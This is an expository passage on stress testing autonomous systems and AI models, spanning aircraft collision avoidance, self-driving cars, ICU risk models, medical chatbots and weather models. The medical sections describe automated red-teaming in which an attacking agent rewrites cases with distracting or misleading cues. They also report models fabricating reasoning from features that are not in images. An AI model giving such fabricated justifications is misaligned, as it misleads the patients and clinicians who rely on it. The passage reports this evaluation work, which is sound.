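The drawback of using seeds is that neighbouring ones are unrelated. For example, seed 41 might produce level flight and seed 42 a hard turn, so the agent cannot slightly adjust a promising disturbance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) instead used a neural network that chooses the disturbances directly. A simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing while the agent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The network found likelier collisions than tree search in all three scenarios.

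The network also needed under 1% as many simulator steps as tree search in two scenarios and 43% as many in the third. This comparison favours the network because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average count for tree search by 100 to allow for repeated runs. For single runs, tree search would have needed fewer steps in the third scenario. The network also takes the simulator's state as an input, which sealed software may not provide.

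### Near collisions in the ACAS X tests

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Lee and colleagues were on the validation team for its successor, ACAS X, and tested prototypes while the FAA was developing it. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The agent controlled how they flew otherwise, and a statistical model of US radar data supplied the probabilities.

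The agent found a near collision in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. In one near collision, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversed instruction came too late. Other near collisions happened only when pilots first did the opposite of what the system told them, or suddenly accelerated towards a nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these cases extremely rare. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent them, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts.

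The most important fault appeared with three aircraft. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, the messages that one receives from the other two can conflict. The aircraft receiving conflicting messages normally stays level and the others fly around it. In the failures that the agent found, all three received conflicting messages. The system gave them all the same vertical rate to follow, so they closed in on each other without separating in height. When Lee and colleagues reported this to the developers, they learned that the ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about the problem and were working on it. The search had therefore confirmed a real design fault without any knowledge of the code.

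The 18% figure is the share of searches that succeeded, not the risk of a collision. Each search began with two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together, and the agent had 2,000 runs to find a near collision. Lee and colleagues also cite random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory that measured the risk itself. In nearly 6 million encounters, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 5,700 with a later version of ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS. These are risks per simulated encounter, and most flights never have such an encounter. When a search fails, it is hard to tell whether no near collision was possible from that starting position or the agent missed one.

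To test whether the learning helped, the researchers gave tree search and ordinary random simulation the same computing time on the same 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near collisions as computing time increased, while random simulation found none.

### Comparing a new system with an old one

A regulator deciding whether to replace a system needs to know whether the new one fails in situations the old one would have handled. Differential stress testing runs two simulators in parallel on the same seeds, one for each system. The agent gains the bonus if the new system fails and loses it if the old one does. Its reward also rises when the aircraft pass closer together under the new system and further apart under the old one.

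Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X allowed a near collision that TCAS avoided. They then swapped the systems and found 39 paths on which TCAS allowed a near collision that ACAS X avoided. Paths from the same starting position may be nearly identical, so the number of starting positions is a better guide. The 28 paths came from 10 positions and the 39 from 22. ACAS X also did better in random simulations on large sets of encounters, with 17 to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

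The differential test also revealed a drawback of ACAS X, which gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer before alerting. When aircraft were climbing or descending very fast, this delay sometimes left too little time. The researchers judged all 28 cases to be rare in practice and reported that their results contributed to the certification case. RTCA, the body that sets the standard, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The search therefore both found failures and helped people decide whether those that remained were acceptable.

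### Unavoidable and repetitive failures

The basic reward depends on whether a collision occurs, not on who caused it. In two of Koren and colleagues' three crossing scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, and the collision gave the car's designer nothing to fix. The third was more useful because it suggested that the car should also monitor the pavement. The car did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it very little time to brake.

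The search can also return the same kind of failure repeatedly, because once the agent has found one way to cause a collision, it earns more reward by refining that method than by looking for another. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested the original reward with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures the search returned were of one type, in which a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

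They tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments. One adds a bonus that is larger the more a failure's paths differ from those of earlier failures. Of the 25 failures found with this bonus, 15 were caused by pedestrians, 4 happened because the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 happened because the second car came too close to the first.

The other change is to count a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical definition of careful driving, for more than a set fraction of the time. The rules include a minimum safe distance. With the researchers' settings, a car travelling at 11 metres per second must begin to brake about 9 metres from a stationary person. In most of the collisions the agent then found, the car had broken the rules in more than a quarter of the time steps.

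The second change depends on the definition of blame. The 9-metre distance assumes that the car reacts instantly. With a reaction time of one second, the same formula gives 22 metres, and many more collisions would count as the car's fault. Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these settings with care. A strict filter can also remove useful cases, such as a collision where the car obeyed every rule but a cautious driver would have slowed earlier.

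These early driving studies used a simple textbook model of a driver. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, instead tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry. In simulation, a car cut in front of the lorry, and the agent added errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with random simulation and with a method based on a diffusion model, a type of generative model. That method starts with random error patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains the model to produce more like them, and repeats.

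| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing was by far the cheapest way to produce a collision, at about 2 cents of computing time each, against 52 cents for the diffusion model. But its collisions were much less probable, even though the method is designed to find the most likely ones. The agent had converged on one pattern, in which it pushed the car's apparent position to the right before the leftward error that caused the crash. The unnecessary push to the right made the whole sequence less likely.

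The size of the penalty for a run without a collision may be part of the reason. In the researchers' preliminary trials, reducing it from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72% but raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124. A tester who judges such a search by its collision rate will therefore tend to choose settings that produce far-fetched collisions. Of the diffusion model's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time the lorry would have had to brake, and five were failures of the planner. Warner and colleagues then grouped the collisions they had found by shared error patterns.

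The method has spread beyond aircraft and road vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it for ships' control systems.

### From a failure to its probability

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the first two. For the third, let f(x) be 1 if a run with disturbances x fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability μ is the average of f(x) when disturbances occur as often as they do in reality. Random simulation estimates μ by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs, but when failures are rare, the estimate is usually zero.

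Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws n runs from a different distribution q, in which failures are frequent, and weights each failure by how much rarer it is in reality:

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Suppose a drone crashes whenever it meets a certain gust, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight. A tester who simulates 1,000 ordinary flights has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. If the tester makes the gust occur in half of the flights, about 500 will crash. Each crash is weighted by the gust's real probability divided by its simulated probability, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash probability is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true value. If chance produced 480 crashes instead, the estimate would be 0.000096, only 4% too low.

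The method can also be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the same drone also crashes whenever its altimeter freezes, which happens on 3 in 10,000 flights, and the tester doesn't know this. The true risk is now 0.0004. If q gives a frozen altimeter a probability of only 1 in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that none will appear in 1,000 simulated flights, and the estimate will stay near 0.0001, a quarter of the true risk. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single frozen altimeter has a weight of 0.0003/0.00001 = 30 and raises the estimate to about 0.03, 75 times the true risk.

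*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this kind of error in a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions. A standard adaptive method, which updates q during the search, missed the third region and gave a biased probability estimate. Using a heavier-tailed distribution, which keeps producing unusual values, reduced this risk.

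Long sequences add another difficulty because the weight of a path is the product of one ratio per step. If each ratio lies between ½ and 2, the weights of 50-step paths can range from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, and a handful of runs may determine the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue that earlier methods do not scale to systems with long sequences, and propose choosing the disturbances according to the current state.

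The agent from an adaptive stress test is a natural source for q, since it has already learned which disturbances are dangerous. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), of NASA's Ames Research Center, use an adversarial agent to guide the sampling this way. An agent that has learned only one type of failure would be a poor guide, however, because it could make the estimated probability of failure too low. This is harder to notice than in a list of failures, where the same type would appear repeatedly.

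### Learned traffic and generated worlds

The results of all these tests depend on p, the model of how likely each disturbance is. The early crossing studies used very simple models. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian walks straight ahead on average, with random changes in acceleration, whether or not a car is approaching.

Newer methods learn from recorded traffic how road users behave. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes one of these, STRIVE, which uses gradients to make traffic more dangerous while a learned model of normal driving keeps it plausible. KING adds limits on how vehicles can physically move, and CAT uses dangerous scenarios to train the driving system as well as to test it.

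The learned model does the same job as the log-likelihood in adaptive stress testing, and it creates the same conflict. An adversary held strictly to realistic behaviour has too little freedom to cause failures, but one pushed hard towards collisions behaves in ways that nobody would see on a road. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that real road users are not trying to cause a crash, so an adversary's manoeuvres may be unnatural. Copying recorded traffic produces few failures, because nearly all of it is uneventful. A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, treats this balance as the field's central problem.

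Generative world models simulate everything that the car's sensors detect, as well as the movements of traffic. In February, Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, introduced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so the Waymo World Model can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It produces camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers.

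Engineers can change the car's driving in the simulation, to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or set the weather and the scene by describing them in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explained that replaying recorded drives is not enough because the other cars follow their recorded paths even if the tested car brakes or swerves. A closed-loop simulation lets the other cars react. Waymo also uses an AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for poor driving in tens of billions of simulated miles and on the road, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

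Such a simulator greatly widens the range of events that a company can test, but it does not by itself show how much each one matters. An engineer can request a scene with an elephant in words, but the simulator does not provide the probability of that scene, so such tests alone cannot identify the likeliest failure or establish the overall risk. Waymo's announcement of the model includes examples of realistic scenes, but no figures on how often the car behaves in them as it does on the road.

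### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can exaggerate some failures and hide others, and the aircraft study contains examples of both. It left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots about nearby aircraft, so reckless manoeuvres were probably more common in the simulator than in real flight. It also gave the aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, which would hide failures that depend on sensor noise or disobedient pilots. An adversarial search makes such errors more serious because it is likely to exploit any unrealistic feature that leads to a failure. Warner and colleagues did not examine whether their simulated collisions would occur with a real lorry.

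Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a small number of expensive tests on the target system to correct a large number of cheap simulations. They give each scenario a danger score. In simplified form, the corrected estimate for a type of scenario is

target score ≈ average of (target − β · simulated) in the paired scenarios + β · average simulated score in many scenarios.

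Suppose the target system averages 0.7 in a few scenarios, while the simulator averages 0.5 in the same scenarios and 0.6 over many similar ones. With β = 1, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. The value of β depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the simulator has no influence. In practice, there are too few real target scores, so the method uses scores from a model trained on the target tests. It then chooses new tests that look dangerous and differ from earlier ones.

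With the same number of target tests, Parashar and colleagues found up to twice as many failures as competing methods, including severe ones that the others missed. Their four tasks covered driving, a robot arm, a walking robot and detecting vehicles in images. In the driving and robot-arm tasks, the "target" was a more realistic or simply different simulator, so those results show that the correction works between simulators but don't test whether it works between a simulator and the real world.

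World models could narrow the gap by producing more realistic images, but because they are learned, they can also fail outside their training data. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, reports that generative world models and the driving systems trained with them often degrade sharply under distribution shift. It recommends tests in new cities, with different sensors and in rare interactions. Engineers most need a simulator in these conditions, where they also have the least real data to check it against.

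Familiar hazards can also cause failures. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column from DoNews, notes that Waymo issued two recalls within two months of each other in 2026, one over flooded roads and the other over closed construction zones. Waymo had shown a simulated flood only three months before the first recall. The column argues that a situation covered in training can still lead to a new failure when it coincides with a particular speed, flow of traffic or set of temporary signs. It does not conclude that the world model was defective.

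## Changing the facts of a medical case

Testers who alter a patient's record have no sign of failure as clear as a collision in a driving simulator, because the altered patient never existed and nobody knows what would have happened to them. Instead, they rely on knowing how a change to the case should affect the response. They can't say exactly how likely a patient is to die, but they know that the risk should rise if the patient's breathing starts to fail. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it is a form of what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluation.

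If f(x) is the system's output for a case x, and x′ is the same case after the change, typical relations are as follows.

| Change to the case | Right response | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs worsen | Predicted risk rises | f(x′) > f(x) |
| Answer options appear in a new order | Same diagnosis | f(x′) = f(x) |
| A picture of another disease replaces the original | Diagnosis changes to match | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
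| The decisive picture disappears | System declines to answer | f(x′) = "cannot tell" |

When two outputs violate a relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. But outputs can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. A system that gives every patient the same diagnosis passes every reordering test. A system whose estimate rises only from 1% to 2% as a patient nears death passes the first test in the table, but no hospital would sound an alarm at 2%.

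### Making healthy records critical

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tests models that use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The data for the main models covered 21,139 past cases, 13.2% of which ended in death. The researchers trained the models on 70% of these cases and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

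The researchers started with the records of five real patients who survived with healthy readings throughout. In the simplest tests, they varied one vital sign, such as breathing rate, across the whole range found in the data. For each value, they generated 48 hourly readings around it and left the rest of the record unchanged. In other tests, they changed two or six vital signs at once, or lowered the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye opening, speech and movement after a brain injury. This produced 177,507 cases. They labelled a case "death" if its readings stayed in a range that the medical literature treats as critical. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases.

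An estimate above 22% counted as an alarm. The table shows the share of critical cases that each of three models missed. An LSTM is a neural network that reads measurements in time order. The channel-wise version processes each kind of measurement separately before combining them.

| Model | Missed, one abnormal vital sign | Missed, several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.3% | 93.8% |
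| LSTM | 62.2% | 54.3% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 77.6% | 30.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that 66% of "injuries" went unrecognised. The six figures in the table average 63.5%, but they range from under a third to nearly all.

Logistic regression did badly because it adds up weighted measurements, which means its estimate can only rise or only fall as one measurement increases. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, but the model can't give a higher estimate for both. Most of its weights were also negative. When the researchers raised six vital signs to critically high levels together, its estimate fell below its estimate for the original healthy patient in every case.

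Neural networks can learn that very high and very low values are both dangerous, as the LSTM did for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings. But it did not recognize the danger of very slow breathing, high fever or low blood oxygen. The channel-wise LSTM estimated the risk for a patient with a body temperature below 34 °C at 8% or less. A transformer, a more recent type of network, responded to more of the changes but also missed very slow breathing and high fever.

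In the coma cases, the channel-wise LSTM raised its risk estimate when the patient was less impaired, which is an error regardless of how anyone labelled the cases. It estimated a 1% risk for a patient with normal eye opening and speech but no movement, and 58% when the patient could move a little.

The researchers also worsened healthy records by following the LSTM's gradient, much as the calculated attacks on images do. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 resulting patients were in serious danger. Together, the three models raised the alarm in 44% of their attempts. This part of the study is weaker evidence because there were few cases and the method pushes each one towards the LSTM's borderline between alarm and no alarm. The LSTM's estimates for the cases it caught averaged 22 or 23%, barely enough for an alarm.

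Pias and colleagues measured how far the synthetic patients were from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to move to match another. The cases with several abnormal signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set, so a critic could object that the synthetic patients are too strange. The researchers accept that some loss of performance was to be expected, but call the failures unacceptable for clinical use because real patients can arrive in these conditions.

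That reply is persuasive for a patient who is barely breathing, but weaker for the full set of cases, nearly all of which come from five patients. A patient whose body temperature stays below 34 °C for two days is unlikely to have ideal readings on everything else, and one who is awake and talking but can't move at all probably has some form of paralysis. The "death" label is also a simplification, since many patients with critical readings survive because staff treat them. These problems make the exact miss rates uncertain, but it is much harder to excuse an estimate that falls as the patient gets worse.

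### Taking away the picture

A team at Microsoft Research posted a set of stress tests for medical question-answering models in September 2025, and *Nature Medicine* later published them. The questions came mainly from two medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and each was a multiple-choice question with a case description and a picture. The table shows the percentage of NEJM questions that five models answered correctly. The middle rows cover a subset of questions that can't be answered properly without the picture, and the last two cover the questions used in the picture-swapping test.

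| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, with picture | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| All questions, no picture | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 37.3 |
| Picture-dependent, with picture | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| Picture-dependent, no picture | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 3.4 |
| Same, options reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
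| Same, all wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Original picture | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| Picture of another option | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

A model can legitimately score well without the picture, because the written case may contain enough information for the diagnosis. On the JAMA questions, GPT-5 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without pictures, and clinicians who rated the question sets for the researchers judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text. The researchers made the picture-dependent subset to account for this. With five options per question, guessing would score 20% on that subset, but four of the models scored between 33% and 38% without the picture.

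A doctor forced to guess would also beat 20%, because age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely. The models could have beaten it the same way, but the tests with altered options count against this explanation. An inference from the patient's symptoms should not depend on the order of the options, yet reordering them lowered three models' scores by 4 to 6 points. Changes that small could partly be chance, and o4-mini's score stayed the same.

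Replacing the four wrong options gave clearer results. As the researchers swapped one, two, three and then all four for plausible alternatives, GPT-5's score without the picture fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5 had apparently relied on the original set of options, which the researchers attribute to shallow patterns in the wording. Alternatively, the new wrong answers may have happened to fit the text better than the old ones.

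When the picture was included, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The researchers conclude that the picture influences the answer more when the shortcuts in the text are weaker. The new options may also have been easier to rule out by looking at the picture.

GPT-4o mostly declined to choose an answer when the picture was missing. That was the right response, but the accuracy score counted it as an error, so the model's 3.4% looks like the worst result in the table. One of the five parts of the researchers' overall robustness score has the same defect, because it deducts marks for any fall in accuracy when the picture is missing, even if the model sensibly declined to answer.

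The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "unknown", which let the models abstain. GPT-5's accuracy without the picture rose by 5 points, about the gain expected from guessing among one fewer option. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gained more than 8 points each, while o3 lost about 3.

In the swapped-picture test, the new picture made a formerly wrong option the right answer. Four models' scores fell by between 24 and 34 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 5 from a low starting score. The researchers attribute the losses to memorised links between pictures and answers. However, the written case stayed the same, and a conflict between text and picture gives even a careful reader some reason to hesitate.

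Finally, the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. On the NEJM questions and a set of radiology questions, this lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers read the reasoning and found that models sometimes justified correct answers with features that were not in the picture. In other cases, a model misread the picture at the start and the later steps reinforced the mistake. Some models described regions of the picture step by step, but the descriptions had no consistent bearing on the answer. A manual audit like this shows that models sometimes fabricate reasoning, but it does not reliably measure how often.

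OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, so the scores describe the technology in 2025. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a similar gap between text and images in a smaller test. Ten models got 88.4% of written questions about low back pain right but made poor diagnoses from images alone, though the image test was exploratory.

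### Red-teaming that adapts to the model

All these tests apply the same change to every model. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can instead adapt to each model's answers. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated this with an attacking agent. Models' accuracy fell steeply under attack on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The researchers then tested models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice.

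Doctors wrote criteria for each HealthBench case. Some describe what an answer must contain, such as a referral to an emergency department, and others what it must avoid, such as prescribing antibiotics. The agent takes a case in which the model met a criterion and rewrites the case to make the model fail that criterion. It has three methods for open-ended cases: introducing distracting details, misleading cues that exploit biases in judgement, and physiologically impossible facts.

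Pan and colleagues attacked the six best models this way and found that all of them lacked robustness. The top model, OpenAI's o3, scored only 42% on these cases even before the attacks. Newer models have since replaced o3. According to MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, the code and data accompany the paper, so other researchers can repeat the audit on current models.

Because the agent looks for failures, the success rate of such an attack does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues' 18% was not the risk of an aircraft collision for the same reason. The agent also starts only from criteria that the model has met, so the result can only get worse. Language models vary from one run to the next, so some answers would fail if the tester asked the same question again. Repeating the unaltered case the same number of times would show how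 many.

The rewriting must also preserve the relation. An irrelevant story about a neighbour should leave the advice unchanged, but an impossible blood pressure should change it, because the best response may be to question the reading and the doctors' original criterion may no longer be the right one.

### Emergencies described to a chatbot

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can recommend how urgently a person should see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it with 30 invented patients. The researchers wrote each case in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added examination findings and test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles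 to care such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total.

Three doctors set the right level of urgency on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. In the half of the written cases that had one right level, the chatbot did well in the middle of the scale but badly at both ends. Its responses were correct 93.0% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks. But it gave 64.8% of the patients who could stay at home more urgent advice than they needed, and it told 33 of 64 emergency patients (51.6%) that they could wait 24 to 48 hours.

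The 51.6% figure comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such error in 128 responses. If all six emergencies count equally, the error rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%. The study therefore shows a serious weakness on at least one condition that becomes dangerous as it develops, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

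The ketoacidosis case also violated a relation. Given only the symptoms, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. When blood results confirmed the condition, it did so only 11 times, often because it described the ketoacidosis as mild or early. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition.

Race, sex and obstacles to care should not change how urgent a case is, and the researchers found no significant effect of any of them. However, the test was too small to rule out a difference. The results are compatible with a rate of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

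Reassurance from a friend or relative did affect the advice in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the advice given after reassurance stayed within the acceptable range.

The clearest failure involved a banner that offers a suicide helpline. A 27-year-old patient described weeks of suicidal thoughts, including of an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also gave normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The researchers then tried five more patients with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only 4 of all 14 written versions, and it was more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who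 had. The researchers suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

### Newer chatbots and real patients

OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT Health since the test. Researchers have tested newer models, but on different cases, so those results can't show whether anyone has fixed the asthma failure. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These rates are well below 51.6%, but even the lowest is 8%, and newer versions of some of these models are already in use.

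Chatbots still handle suicidal patients unevenly. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared how three chatbots responded to older people in crisis. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response 12 times out of 30, Gemini 8 times and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, 4 times.

A stricter design sets the pass mark in advance. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for missed urgent cases to be below 5%. The assistant underrated the urgency of 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%, with an interval of 4.6 to 9.8%), so it failed. It would also have failed with 16 errors (3.9%), because the upper end of the interval would still have been above 6%.

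All these patients are invented, so the objection about realism applies here too. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of 33 studies, found that only 19 reported involving experts. Without a clinician's check, a tester may not notice that an edit has changed the right answer or produced a patient who couldn't exist.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were probably easier than real ones, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. This is plausible for the information the chatbot received, but the answer format may have made the task harder. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could have told the asthma patient to see a doctor tomorrow and to call an ambulance if breathing got worse. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

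Evidence from real patients is more reassuring but limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that between 2% and 17.2% of assessments were not urgent enough, depending on the study and how it defined this. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI's advice. In one study, researchers checked 21 critical assessments individually and found no harm to patient safety. But even if the true rate of harm were 13%, researchers checking only 21 cases would find no harm about one time in twenty.

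*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. It recommends using benchmarks to find promising systems but not to justify deploying them. Stress tests built from exam questions and written cases partly share this weakness. They can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about an asthma attack, but finding out how many patients would follow that advice requires a study of patients.

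## Events more extreme than the training record

A model extrapolates when it correctly handles an event more extreme than any in its training data. Testers can check for this in two ways. They can remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and test it on events as strong as those they removed. They can also test the existing model on record-breaking events that happened after its training ended. Retraining shows how a model performs without a particular kind of example, but it takes a lot of computation. Testing on new record-breaking events takes little computation and works with any model, but testers can't control which similar events were in the training data.

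Weather forecasting suits both methods because forecasters learn the true outcome within days, whereas nobody can learn the true outcome for an invented patient. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually with data from 1979 onwards.

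### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed data with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics, roughly Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

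| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

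The random removal rules out the explanation that the model had too little data. Sun and colleagues also trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 25 models in all, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky run.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the models trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without them began with Lee weakening, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have shown that anything was wrong. These models also forecast weakening when the researchers started them from storms that were already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data.

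Ordinary scores did not reveal this defect. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other models did. A cyclone's path depends on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The experiment covers one type of event and one fairly early AI model. Training each copy took about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models need much more computing power. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

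### Learning from storms elsewhere

The models trained without strong storms from one ocean basin did much better than those trained without any strong storms, so they had learned something from strong storms in other basins. They were still usually less accurate than the models trained on all the data. In the western Pacific, they matched those models on only 3 of 13 storms, perhaps because that basin accounts for about half of the strong cyclones in the data.

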